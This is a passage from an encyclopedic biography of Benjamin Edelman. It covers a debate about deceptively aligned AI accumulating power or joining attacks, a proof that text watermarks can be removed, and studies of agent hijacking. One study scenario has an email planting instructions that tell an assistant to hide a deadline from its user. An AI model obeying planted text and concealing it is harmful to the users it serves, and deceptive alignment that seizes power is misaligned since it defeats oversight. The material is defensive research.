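- If the goal sits in a separate part of the system, developers might be able to penalise long-term goals directly. Vivek Hebbar, a commenter, asked what such a penalty would look like.
- A model with a long-term goal has to work out afresh, in each training episode, that doing the task well serves that goal. A model that simply has the right short-term goal can learn from all the episodes together, and so should perform better.
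- The second hypothesis requires deceptive alignment to occur all the time, and so its occurring often would not be enough.

The last point is correct about the hypothesis as Barak and Edelman worded it. But Christiano replied that occasional deception would still be dangerous if developers could not tell which models were deceptive, or if the honest ones proved less useful. That suggests loss of control could happen even if the second hypothesis is false. People could have excellent short-term AI and still hand important work to a deceptive system by mistake.

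Marks raised the related difficulty that an AI that plans no better than a human can still accumulate money and power, which are useful for almost any goal, until it is strong enough to act. Edelman asked why it would be more likely to succeed than a person with the same ambition who used short-term AI. He argued that measures such as coordination and the threat of retaliation could restrain both, as long as the AI was not much more capable than its human-run rivals.

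Edelman and Barak advised putting more effort into prevention, such as software mathematically proved to be secure, since this would also stop malicious humans. Christiano answered that people would come to depend on AI for their defence, and that if the defending systems were misaligned too, they might join the attack. Edelman later took up security work.

### Later evidence

In 2022 Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings. This is no longer true. In *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), DeepSeek trained a language model mainly by rewarding correct final answers to mathematics and programming problems. One version's accuracy on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, even though the reward might come only after thousands of words of reasoning. The fourth claim helps explain why this worked. The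 model had already learned from a vast amount of text and solved some problems from the start, so it received useful rewards early.

A computer can check the answer to such a problem immediately, so solving one is short-term work in the essay's sense. The progress fits what Edelman and Barak expected of AI engineers, but it doesn't test their claims about AI chief executives.

Trials of forecasting and business are more relevant to that question. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in October 2025 that expert human forecasters still beat the best language models on its ForecastBench test, but that models might catch up around the end of 2026. The first claim is that over long horizons nobody can do much better than simple rules, and models matching the experts would not refute it. Testing that claim would require questions that remain open for years.

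In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic had a Claude model run a small shop in its office for about a month, and the shop lost money. Newer models with better tools did better in a second phase that year. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the early failure is poor evidence about current systems. Running a shop also differs greatly from running a company whose strategy takes a decade to produce results.

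The second hypothesis remains open because no one has run the contest between two companies over several years. Barak now works on OpenAI's alignment team as well as at Harvard, and has continued to write about the subject on his own, for example in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (January 2025) and *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (June 2025). Edelman has commented only on the 2022 essay on the forum.

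## Work on language-model safety and the security of AI agents

During his last academic year at Harvard, Edelman published three papers about the safety of language models, two of them with Barak. The first was about watermarks, which let a developer check whether its model produced a given text. A text watermark is usually a slight statistical bias in the choice of words. Readers do not notice it, but a program with the right secret key can detect it in a long enough passage. In July 2023, leading AI companies had promised the White House to develop ways to show that content is AI-generated, with watermarks as the main example.

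### What watermarks can and cannot do

In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Hanlin Zhang, Edelman, Barak and three co-authors call a watermark strong if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without making the text noticeably worse. They proved that no watermark is strong under two assumptions:

1. An attacker can tell whether a text is a good response to the prompt.
2. Good responses are plentiful and closely connected, so that small changes that preserve quality can turn one into almost any other.

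The result depends on false alarms being rare. A detector that often flags text the model did not write is of little use, so only a small share of the good responses to a prompt can carry the mark. If the detector flags 1% of them, an attacker who can swap the original for another good response, chosen more or less at random, escapes detection about 99% of the time. The theorem shows that the two assumptions make such a swap possible, even for an attacker who knows neither the secret key nor which watermark the developer used. In experiments, a single attack removed three published text watermarks with only a minor loss of quality.

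The paper argues that even if nobody else can produce text as good as the developer's model does, an attacker with a weaker model may still be able to remove the watermark, because judging a text is easier than writing it. It expects this to become more plausible as models improve. The second assumption fails for very short answers, such as the name of a capital city, but these can't carry a watermark either, because there is only one correct answer. The defender has a better chance with long texts whose value depends on fine detail, such as a difficult proof, because an attacker who cannot follow the proof may not notice when a change breaks it.

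Weaker watermarks that survive particular kinds of change, such as the deletion of a few words, remain possible. They work against people who make no serious effort to remove them, and they can help a developer keep its own model's output out of the training data for its next model. They are a poor defence against a well-funded disinformation campaign. The theorem doesn't apply when a camera or publisher cryptographically signs genuine material instead, because an attacker then has to forge a mark rather than remove one.

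### Uncertainty and open problems

*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024), by Ahdritz, Qin, Edelman and colleagues, is about two reasons a model may be unsure of the next word. After "The capital of Bhutan is", a weak model is unsure because it lacks a fact. After "Her favourite colour is", even a perfect model would have to guess. A model's probabilities for the next word can look much the same in both cases, but only the first kind of uncertainty is a sign that the model may be about to invent a fact.

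Nobody knows the true probabilities for ordinary text, so the researchers used a much larger model's predictions as a stand-in. Where the small model was unsure and the large one was confident, they assumed the small model lacked knowledge. They then trained simple linear classifiers on the small model's internal activity to predict where the large model would be more confident. The classifiers were accurate, even on kinds of text they had not seen in training. As with hidden progress, measuring activity inside the network revealed information that its output did not show. The stand-in is imperfect because it cannot distinguish a fact that neither model has learned from one that nobody could know.

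The third paper, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024), is a survey with about forty authors, including Edelman. It lists 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions. The challenges concern the scientific understanding of the models, the methods for developing and deploying them, and their effects on society. Because it has so many authors, the survey is weak evidence of Edelman's own views on any one challenge. One of the challenges covers prompt injection, which became the main subject of his work in government.

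### How agents come to obey strangers

AI agents read a lot of text that their users did not write, which exposes them to agent hijacking, an attack in which instructions planted in data make an agent act against its user. In one test scenario from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an email assistant whether anything urgent has arrived. One of the new messages is an advertisement that also tells the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the assistant obeys, the summary looks normal and the user misses the deadline.

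CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes this as a new form of an old computer security problem, the lack of a clear boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted data. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the email as a single input. Developers train models to prioritize some parts of that input over others, but this learned tendency can fail, and nothing in a transformer's design guarantees that the model will give less weight to text from a stranger. Database programmers solved a similar problem by sending commands and data separately, but that is much harder for an agent, which has to read the email to do its job.

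### The January 2025 tests

The US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, published the study on 17 January 2025. The study's subject is close to Edelman's work, since TechCongress describes his team's task as tracking how vulnerable AI systems are to attack and promoting their secure development and use. But CAISI credits the study to its technical staff without naming anyone, so his part in it is unclear.

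The testers used AgentDojo, a set of simulations by researchers at ETH Zurich that cover office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. In each test, an agent receives an ordinary task and, while doing it, comes across planted instructions to do something else. The attack succeeds if the agent carries them out. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been among the most resistant models in AgentDojo's own results.

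The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. The institute and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the office tasks and tested them on the rest, where the best attack succeeded 81% of the time. The testers had not seen those tasks while writing the attacks, so the increase can't come from tailoring each attack to its task. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings.

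The testers next took five planted tasks and tried each attack repeatedly. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, 25 attempts would practically always succeed, so the 80% figure means that the agent resisted some attacks nearly every time. Repetition matters most for attacks that work only occasionally. An attack that works 5% of the time has about a 72% chance (1 − 0.95²⁵) of succeeding at least once in 25 independent attempts.

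If few attacks in a fixed set succeed, that is only weak evidence that a model is safe, because it may still fail against new ones. Testers need to write attacks for each new model and repeat them as often as a real attacker could. Edelman had studied a related problem with Shavit, in which people who know a rule change their behaviour to suit it, but in this case the people adapting are hostile.

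Averaging results across the five tasks can also mislead, because it gives each task the same weight however much harm it could do. The tasks ranged from emailing a stranger a harmless message to copying the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The agent seldom stole files on this scale, but it often downloaded and ran a malicious program, which could give an attacker access to the whole computer.

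These percentages come from tests of one model in a simulation, and Anthropic has since replaced that model several times. The method remains more relevant than the results, and a public competition later applied it on a much larger scale.

### The public competition

Edelman is a co-author of a paper that Dziemian and colleagues published in March 2026 about a competition to hijack AI agents. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran the competition over about three weeks with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against agents running on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The agents used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen.

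To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take the harmful action and give the user no sign in its final reply that anything was wrong. Dziemian and colleagues added the second condition because most people read only the final reply, and an agent's full log is too long to check by hand. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model judged the reply.

Attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Claude Opus 4.5, participants found a working attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. More capable models were only slightly more resistant overall, and with 13 models the link could easily be chance.

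The much higher 81% in the earlier study doesn't necessarily mean that agents had since become that much safer, because it describes a finished attack, whereas the competition's rates also count every failed draft. Participants submitted only about a quarter of their attempts for judging, and 12.8% of those submissions succeeded, compared with 3.2% of all attempts. Dziemian and colleagues also replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models, and the share that worked ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B. Most of these attacks had originally succeeded against the less resistant models, so the more resistant ones look better than they would against attacks written for them.

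In the replays, attacks carried over mainly in one direction. Those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the organisers' 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues take this as a sign that different companies' models share weaknesses in how they follow instructions. They recommend adding defences outside the model, such as limiting what an agent may do and preventing untrusted text from deciding its next action. The 2022 essay favoured the same general kind of prevention.

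The competition was easier for attackers than real life in some respects, because they saw the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are within a single turn. That claim is too strong if it is meant to cover more determined attackers, because successes kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate throughout the competition and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

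Effort also varied between models and scenarios, although similar numbers of people attacked most models. The organisers switched off step-by-step reasoning for ten of the 13 models. In the replays, 30% of the attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 with reasoning on and 35% with it off, so the other models might also have done better with reasoning. Some co-authors work for Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta, whose models were in the competition. Participants saw the models only under random names, so favouritism in the attacks is unlikely.

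Edelman is one of three co-authors from CAISI, and all four lead contributors work for Gray Swan. CAISI writes in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that its role was to contribute to the methods of analysis, and that it will receive data from the competition to improve its own tests. The UK institute and AI companies sponsored the competition.

### Newer models

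Developers have since replaced most of the 13 models, and Gray Swan has held more rounds. Abdulhamid, Abuelsorour and colleagues (2026) list rounds up to August 2026 in *Beam Model Technical Report*. They work for Reflection, which released its first openly downloadable model, Beam, in November.

Reflection also tested Beam and ten other open models with one fixed attack from AgentDojo. The attack never succeeded against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or Kimi K3 in 949 tests each, but it succeeded in 3.1% of tests on Beam and 43.4% on Inkling 1T. A short standing instruction to ignore commands found in retrieved content cut Inkling's rate to 1.1%. Several newer models have clearly learned to resist this attack, but they may not resist new ones, since the January 2025 study found a weakness to new attacks despite a score of 11% on known ones.

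In a second test, Gray Swan used an automated attacker that could adapt, making up to 200 attempts per scenario against Beam in hijacking and several other areas. Abdulhamid and colleagues report that in hijacking, as in most of those areas, single attempts rarely worked, but a persistent search could still succeed in most scenarios. Both can be true because an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 independent attempts. Neither test covered the leading closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

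### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

Edelman's employer has changed its name twice since he arrived. The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In June 2025, according to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST (2025) said the centre would stay within the agency and serve as industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI systems. SSTI, an organisation that follows science and technology policy, noted that the Commerce Department had also changed the centre's priorities. The new priorities included guidelines for the security of AI systems and voluntary agreements with developers.

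CAISI no longer had "safety" in its name, but the work on agents fitted its new priorities well. It put its new name on the hijacking study and later found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were easier to hijack than leading American ones.

The second change followed an executive order of 29 September 2026, in which President Trump told the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*). The centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The order gives SI the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, so the new name doesn't restrict the centre to systems that surpass people. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists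 serving as industry's main contact as the centre's first task, now for "commercial SI systems".

The old terms remain on some government websites. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both "AI" and "SI" on the websites of the State and Energy departments. Edelman's NIST page, which predates the order, still has the name CAISI.

Control of the centre has been changing too. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials, whom the report did not name, to the White House. On 8 November, PBS News (*AP sources*, 2026) and ABC News (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026) carried an Associated Press story that White House officials had asked the centre's staff to report to them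 informally, which raised concerns about its independence. The story also said that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

It has since published at least one technical document. On 24 November, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST invited comments on a draft from the centre about measuring uplift, meaning how much an AI system adds to what people can do without it. Comments are open until 22 February 2027.
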